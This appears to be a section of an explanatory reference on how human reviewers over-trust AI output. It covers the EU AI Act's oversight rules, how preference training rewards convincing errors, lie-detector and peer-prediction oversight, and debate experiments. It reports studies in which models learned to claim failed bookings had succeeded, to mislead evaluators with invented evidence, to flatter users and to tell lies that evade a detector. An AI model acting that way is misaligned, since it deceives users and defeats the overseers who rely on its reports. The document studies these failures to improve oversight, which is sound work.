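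In practice the two biases are probably harder to separate. On Levine's theory, people look for evidence of a lie only after something has made them suspicious, so truth bias could also lower P(check). If it cut P(check) from 30% to 10% for the reviewer with both biases, the chance of catching an error would fall from 41% to 27%. Someone who only counted skipped checks would attribute the extra ones to automation bias. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who rejected every report would catch every error.

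We can use the formula to estimate how often Skitka's students looked at their instruments. A wrong instruction gave no sign of being wrong, so P(catch unaided) was close to zero. Students without the aid caught 97% of the six unannounced events by watching the instruments. If those with the aid were equally reliable whenever they looked, they must have checked about 36% of the wrong instructions to reject 35% of them. At the other extreme, participants in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues had little to check claims against beyond their own knowledge, so nearly everything depended on whether they believed the AI.

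### Whether the biases compound in practice

No published study seems to have measured both biases in the same people, but researchers could use the formula to design one. They would give reviewers a mix of true and false AI reports and log whether they opened the underlying records. For a random selection of reports, they would remove the records to measure how well people judge from reading alone. For another random selection, they would require reviewers to examine the records. These three conditions would supply all the terms in the formula, and the same reviewers' rejections of true reports would show their false alarms.

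Until then, the case that the two biases compound rests on factors that could plausibly strengthen both, such as workload. Busy people have less attention for checking, and Gilbert's interrupted readers were more likely to remember false statements as true. The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue samples whether the percentage of tumor cells was above 25%, and then saw an AI's advice. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not change this rate, though it did appear to make their estimates less accurate when they were misled. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

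Fluent explanations could also strengthen both biases. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that they make a language model's advice more credible. They might also reduce checking, because a reader who has followed a page of reasoning can feel they have already checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews research on AI in diagnosis, cites one study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites a study in which visual explanations failed to undo the harm from biased AI advice.

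The subject matter may have a similar effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers would then check least on difficult technical work, where they are also least able to judge a claim by reading it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people also sided with an AI adviser more often than with a human one, but greater trust doesn't necessarily mean less checking.

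Other evidence suggests that people trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. Either aversion or unskilled use of the tool could explain this. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports that people also tend to reject an AI's confident accusations of lying.

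Labeling text as AI-generated might also make readers more suspicious, although in the experiments in the previous section it made little difference whether people thought they were dealing with a person or a machine.

Aversion and automation bias can coexist. A physician may override an AI on a diagnosis they feel sure about and accept its advice on one they have not thought about. Experts may be both more averse and harder to mislead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), although the sample was small. But wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

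Aversion to AI is also no substitute for checking its outputs. Like a warning about deception, it may only lead people to reject more of everything, including sound work.

I think the two biases probably compound when checking is optional and takes effort, because people who skip the check have to judge the report by reading it, which people do badly. The size of the combined effect is unknown, and it may be small among specialists reviewing work in their own field.

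### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including software for screening job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) places human oversight among the Act's main requirements for companies that provide such systems. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. The same paragraph requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

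This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products other EU safety laws already cover.

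Knowing about automation bias seems to help with one kind of error but not the other. In a second flight experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group only that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second group that they had to. They gave a third group the same order to verify, but also told them that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described both kinds of error and how to prevent them.

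The students in the third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could verify. They still missed as many unannounced events as the other groups. The order to verify made no significant difference without the explanation, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

The study of physicians in Pakistan is a less direct test. All the participants had taken a course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. However, physicians who had not taken it might have done worse.

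The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs. That would help people who overestimate an AI, but Skitka's students underestimated theirs, and accurate information might have made them trust it more. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human oversight relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

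Omission errors are harder to prevent by raising awareness, as recruitment shows. In the process Punzi and colleagues describe, an AI scores applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. A recruiter who knows about automation bias can look more critically at the shortlist. But to notice a strong candidate the AI left out, the recruiter would have to go back to the lower-ranked applications, which is the work the system is supposed to save.

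## What truth-biased ratings do to a model in training

When raters in preference training accept false answers, the model can learn to give more of them. Whether this happens depends on how convincing the false answers are and on how raters treat an honest admission of failure.

### From a rating to a changed model

Raters compare a model's answers to the same prompt, but they are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that training produces. So the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would choose. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

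A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters choose a confident answer over a cautious one 73% of the time, the confident answer's score is one point higher. The formula has no term for truth, and a rater who wrongly believes an answer records the same choice as one who has verified it. The reward model therefore learns to predict what raters believe.

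*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it and how the reward model scores it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.) Developers want correct answers, but training directly raises only the reward model's score, so a wrong answer can score highly if it is convincing enough.

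### When a false claim earns more than an admission

Suppose an AI has failed at a task. It can claim success, which the rater accepts with probability b, or admit failure, which the rater approves of with probability h. If approval is the reward, training favors the false claim whenever b is greater than h, even if the AI has no intention to deceive. Truth bias raises b, the rater's miss rate, while h depends on how raters treat an honest admission of failure.

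*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of training that we can use to estimate the size of the effect. This training multiplies the odds of a false claim, relative to an admission, by e^(β(b − h)), where β is how hard training pushes towards higher rewards. In this invented example, β is 10, and before training the AI makes a false claim in 20% of its failures and admits the rest.

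| Rater | b | h | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of false claims | 0.70 | 0.40 | 83% |
| Catches 55% of false claims | 0.45 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Catches 80% of false claims | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3% |
| Catches 30%, but gives more credit for admissions | 0.70 | 0.75 | 13% |

Better checking helps a great deal, but if a rater catches 55% of false claims, the AI still makes more of them after training than before. With h at 0.40, the rater has to catch more than 60% for training to reduce false claims. The developer could instead tell raters to give more credit for admissions, as in the last row, although too much credit would encourage the AI to give up on tasks it could do.

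Better checking also affects when an AI should attempt an answer. Suppose the AI would be right with probability p, and raters accept 90% of correct answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. Answering earns an average of 0.9p + b(1 − p). If b is 0.70, this is always more than the 0.40 for admitting failure, so training favors answering even when the AI has no idea. If b is 0.20, answering earns more only when p is above about 29%.

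Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common when answers with that trait have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers without it, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the training pressure. When β is large, training can make false answers more common because a few of them score very high, even if false answers score worse on average. But training changes little if the AI almost never gives the false answer to begin with.

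### Assertive and agreeable answers

Raters also respond to how an answer sounds. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models disproportionately assertive. In the model above, assertive wording would raise b by hiding errors, and raters' preference for it would lower h, because people seldom admit failure assertively.

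Raters also tend to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might find such an answer more supportive, or share the user's misconception and see nothing to correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

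Researchers tested whether reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Human ratings therefore seem to encourage honest correction more often than flattery, but exceptions are common.

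### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Their models were small for the time, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote Python code to solve a problem.

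For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose easy tests because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

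The main evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

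| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Across all questions, evaluators' approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher after the model's training, although the model was barely more accurate. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on each program than before and wrote slightly more tests.

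The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less. Programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the one from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests and the one from after training passed 26.8%, yet the evaluator judged the second one correct.

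The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of seeming correct. Those models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up explain much of this effect. During training, Wen and colleagues' code cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passages. The model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

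Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it ended at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts don't explain the whole difference.

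They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real raters often can't check everything either. That is a fair point about raters, but the original paper does not mention the cuts, and a developer would normally want the model itself to see the material it is asked about.

The people in the experiment did accept more wrong answers after training, but the criticism changes what we can conclude from this about ordinary preference training. A reward model that has never seen the passage cannot tell false answers from true ones, so b is as high as the approval rate for correct answers. Supplying the passage improves checking, and it had the effect that the small model predicts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody can check the answers than of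 what usually happens. The programming result may be more reliable, since the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it.

Some researchers accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, gives the example of an updated version of GPT-4o that tried to please users even when that meant making false statements.

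### Feedback from users

Users usually rate an answer soon after reading it, often before they can find out whether it was true. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.

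The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. Here b is clearly greater than h. A rating collected at the airport would presumably have been very different, so asking users later could be an easy way to lower b.

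Williams and colleagues also simulated people asking a chatbot for support with personal problems. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from background details and give them that encouragement, while treating the others appropriately. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The models often scored no worse after this training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

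Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behavior only a little. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some to reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of such users can be enough to produce harmful behavior in a model, but not how common they are.

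### Using a lie detector to decide what to review

A developer could pay experts to check only the answers that most need it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a way of choosing those answers, called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). SOLiD uses a lie detector during training to select which ratings need a second look, not to advise people who use the finished model. The detector is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an answer.

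Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained the detector on 5% of them. In one conversation, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. In the deceptive answer, the assistant says no, although its instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

The researchers simulated the raters too. Cheap raters preferred lies to the truth, but any answer the detector flagged went to an expert who could recognize a lie. An unflagged lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a flagged lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean that raters would prefer an unflagged lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time.

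When models learned by trying out their own answers, they lied more than 85% of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. This happened because training favors the kinds of lies that the detector misses. If training picked lies at random, a much weaker detector might be good enough. With a detector that catches a share t of all lies, a random lie earns 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the truth earns once t is above one third.

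Cundy and Gleave found that several conditions made honesty more likely:

- **A sensitive detector.** They recommend one that catches over 90% of lies, which leaves few examples of successful lies to learn from.
- **Training on a fixed set of answers.** Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, probably because they could not experiment to find out which lies worked.
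- **A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model.** With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, FAR.AI reports that strengthening this penalty cut lying from as much as 95% of answers to as little as 25%.

They also recommend keeping a separate monitor that is not used in training. When trained models did lie, the detector used to train them nearly always missed the lie, so few flags from that detector would be poor evidence of honesty.

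### Larger models

In July 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues) reported results for much larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

The result could have been different, because larger reward models can learn raters' preferences more accurately, including a preference for lies that the detector misses. With weaker detectors, they did. But the larger models were also more honest before the final stage of training, which seems to have outweighed this effect. The downward trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Even 14% is about one answer in seven, but the conversations were designed to give the model something to hide, so the rate in ordinary use could be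 much lower.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried giving flagged answers a low reward without using expert reviewers. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, this left undetected deception at roughly 10–20%, about the same as with experts. This method saves money but also penalizes honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

False alarms were rare when the detector's training data resembled the answers it was later tested on. For most of the models, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged less than 3% of truthful answers. For one family of models, detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged more than 30%. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 are lies. Either kind of detector would catch 18 of them, but a well-matched one would also flag fewer than 30 honest answers. A poorly matched one would flag more than 290, so experts would spend most of their time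 reviewing honest answers.

The detector may also miss false answers that the model does not represent as false. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. This may be because their model's errors were mistakes rather than lies, and a lie detector wouldn't necessarily catch mistakes.

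The scaling study used simulated raters, covered only lies that the conversation itself contradicted, and did not test models that reason at length before answering. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that preference training is becoming a smaller part of model training as developers make more use of tasks that a computer can check. The same problem can arise with these tasks, where b is the chance that a wrong answer passes the automatic check. For example, Wen and colleagues' programming task rewarded code for passing two easy tests.

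### Rewarding answers without a judge

Peer prediction avoids asking anyone to decide whether an answer is true. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economic research on how to get honest answers that nobody can verify. Several AIs answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it can be much weaker, estimates how likely one AI's answer is, both before and after reading another AI's answer. If A and B are the two AIs, A's score is:

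log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose the expert first gives B's answer a probability of 20%. A scores about 0.92 if reading its answer raises this to 50%, and about −0.69 if reading it lowers this to 10%. A can score well without agreeing with B, because a good answer can help the expert predict a bad one. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Unlike a judge in a debate, the expert never has to pick a winner.

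Qiu and colleagues prove that honest, informative answers are the best strategy if the other participants are also honest and everyone has the same prior expectations about how answers relate to one another. The second assumption is unrealistic because real models have different training data, so the researchers also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose expectations differ within limits. Neither proof covers AIs that collude.

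In the main training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was first made less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then trained to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, the scores were generally better at identifying deceptive models when the expert was weaker relative to them. The same was true for Wen and colleagues' misleading reading model.

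The method worked less well when more of the copies were deceptive. With four copies of a model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when only one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Using a much smaller expert reduced this problem. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

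Peer prediction also rewards an AI for reporting its private answer, which may be wrong. If several AIs have learned the same falsehood, perhaps from raters who all believed it, an AI that repeats it will help the expert predict the others' answers and so earn a good score. Developers would therefore need participants that make different mistakes, which may be hard to find if they all learned from similar text and ratings.

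## Showing reviewers the case against an answer

A reviewer who reads one fluent argument for an answer often has no reason to doubt it. One remedy is to have a second AI argue for the opposite answer. This would add two of Levine's triggers for suspicion that a polished report lacks, a third party's warning and a contradiction. Unlike a general warning about deception, a specific objection gives reviewers something to check, so it could help them tell right answers from wrong ones as well as make them more suspicious overall.

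### One advocate or two

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. If training rewards the winner, each AI has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. They assign the AI the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares everyday use of an AI to consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Open consultancy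 is the closer match, since a chatbot normally gives the answer it favors.

Both kinds of consultancy leave the judge to find the flaws in a one-sided case, perhaps by asking questions. In a debate, the opponent points out flaws, so the judge only has to recognize them. Debate relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. A lying debater has to keep a false story consistent under attack, while an honest one may only need to find one serious mistake.

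This assumption could fail if a false argument is too complicated for the judge to follow, or if style influences the judge more than substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that techniques such as jargon and extra length moved human judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had almost no advantage among people who were unsure of the answer, although no opponent challenged the advisers in that study.

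Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Short debates did not make judges more accurate in the first reading tests, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see.

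Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

### Debates about COVID-19

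*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which many people had strong views. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held skeptical ones. The claims were specific enough to be difficult for both groups. For example, someone who believes that masks work might still misjudge a claim that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

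Judges first said whether a claim was true. They then spent three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions before giving a final verdict. The AIs had reference sources to cite. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
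| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical beliefs | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones, though the 4.7 could be chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because a direct test of whether the effect of debate depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant.

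In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges rejected 37% of the consultant's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about 0.66, which is a strong bias towards acceptance. A judge with the same d′ and no bias would have been right about 63% of the time. Removing the bias alone would therefore have raised accuracy by about 3 points over consultancy, but debate raised it by 10. Hearing the other side seems to have given judges useful information as well as making them less trusting. These estimates are rough because the same 68 people made all the judgments.

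Debate also made mainstream judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. They did so in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For both kinds of judge, confidence matched accuracy better after a debate, though they were still overconfident.

A later abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and reports a 4–10% advantage for debate over consultancy. Since the COVID-19 result was 10 points, the advantage was presumably smaller for climate claims.

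### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran experiments in 2026 on scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy among those who had a consultant instead did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

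The result favors debate, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if the debates had only confused people into guessing. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the difference between final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

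Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. An organization with several reviewers may therefore do well to collect their votes separately, without a group discussion.

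Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Reviewers who remain unsure after hearing both sides could therefore pass the question to an expert.

### When the AI is usually right

An AI consultant that is wrong half the time is convenient for experiments, but few people would keep using one. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which the AI was right 75% of the time and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

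In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess, talked to an AI for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They could not look anything up. Before the conversation, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, which amounts to a very short debate.

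In Recchia and colleagues' study, people scored 55% on their own and 71% with the AI's help. That was significantly below the AI's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. The researchers had predicted that people working with the AI would beat the AI alone.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, versus 69% for people who had not read them). However, an unplanned, exploratory analysis found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong.

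The arguments may have worked by making people more cautious in general. On average, participants who had not read them moved towards the AI's answer by the equivalent of going from 50% confidence to about 83%, compared with 50% to about 74% for those who had. Recchia and colleagues found no sign that this caution was greater when the AI was wrong. But general caution should have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, and they saw no clear loss. The result is exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it is encouraging for anyone who cares more about catching errors than about average accuracy.

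People who had read both arguments were also somewhat worse at judging their own chances of being right. This is understandable, since people who simply trust an AI that is right three times in four can have fairly well-calibrated confidence without trying to evaluate its answers.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant ended up with the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. The researchers warn that catching contradictions would not work against a competent liar, or against an AI whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

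Each participant saw one wrong answer, so these 72 cases are 38% of the 192 wrong answers. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, participants must have rejected about 18% of the right answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.60 and a c of about 0.62, close to the figures for consultancy in the COVID-19 study. The true d′ was probably lower, because the AI revealed the right answer in some of the 72 cases.

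### Research that supports a wrong answer

In the second study, which let people check the answers, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded how sure they were, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They could not use other AI systems.

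Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, participants had to choose the best Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in one word. GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up both words, but it also suggested looking into the rest of the sentence, which was identical in both options.

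The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't have it were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 participants, the guidance made people slightly less accurate. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer and no longer required people to fill the 20 minutes. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have worked.

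The guidance also seems to have made people doubt GPT-4's right answers more, but not its wrong ones. People who received it moved less far towards the right answers than everyone else did, and just as far towards the wrong ones.

More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking things up, even when the answer was wrong. Paying them for correct answers did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer often comes with several true statements, and a reviewer who confirms them may count each one as support for the conclusion.

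These participants looked for outside evidence on every question but still made mistakes, because their checks seldom exposed an error.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Some of the questions could have been hard enough that an impartial search would also have pointed towards the wrong answer. To find out, researchers could ask other people to look into the same questions without seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two groups' confidence on the questions the AI got wrong.

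Recchia and colleagues recruited 10 people to work with a search engine but no AI. On average, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who had GPT-4's answers and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Two of the 10 scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to support firm conclusions, but combining people with GPT-4 may have been no more accurate than using either alone.

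### Beating an AI without evaluating it

These results seem to conflict with a well-known study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that questioning techniques such as asking for specific facts and cross-examining the AI had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a different pattern. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. On questions about a long reading passage, the number of messages made no difference.

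Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and someone knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Alone, they would be right 60% of the time. If they accepted the AI's answers to the questions they don't know, and it was right on 75% of those, they would score 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.75), or 80%. They would beat the AI without evaluating any of its arguments. If the AI improved to 99%, the same strategy would beat it by only 0.2 percentage points.

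Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the link between the two doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason to test oversight on questions that reviewers can't already answer, as Recchia and colleagues tried to do.

### Why the results differ

The results depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The table compares the highest accuracy a reviewer could reach by adjusting their criterion with the accuracy they would get by accepting everything. The d′ of 0.60 is the estimate from Recchia's first study, and 1.28 is the d′ of the two invented reviewers at the start of this reference.

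| Share of answers that are wrong | Accept everything | Best possible with d′ = 0.60 | Best possible with d′ = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| 25% | 75% | 75.3% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

When half the answers are wrong, even a poor reviewer can be 12 percentage points more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. When a quarter are wrong, the same reviewer can gain at most 0.3 points, and only by letting through about 94% of the wrong answers. Recchia's participants rejected more answers than such a reviewer would, so their accuracy fell below the 75% they would have reached by accepting everything. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy will therefore tend to make oversight look useless once the AI is usually right.

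This also limits what we can learn about everyday use from the debate experiments. Both Rahman and Carro compared debate with a consultant that had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Fabien Roger, who coined the term "open consultancy", had in mind an even harder test, in which training also rewards the AI for convincing the judge that its chosen answer is right. Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple methods they tried and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

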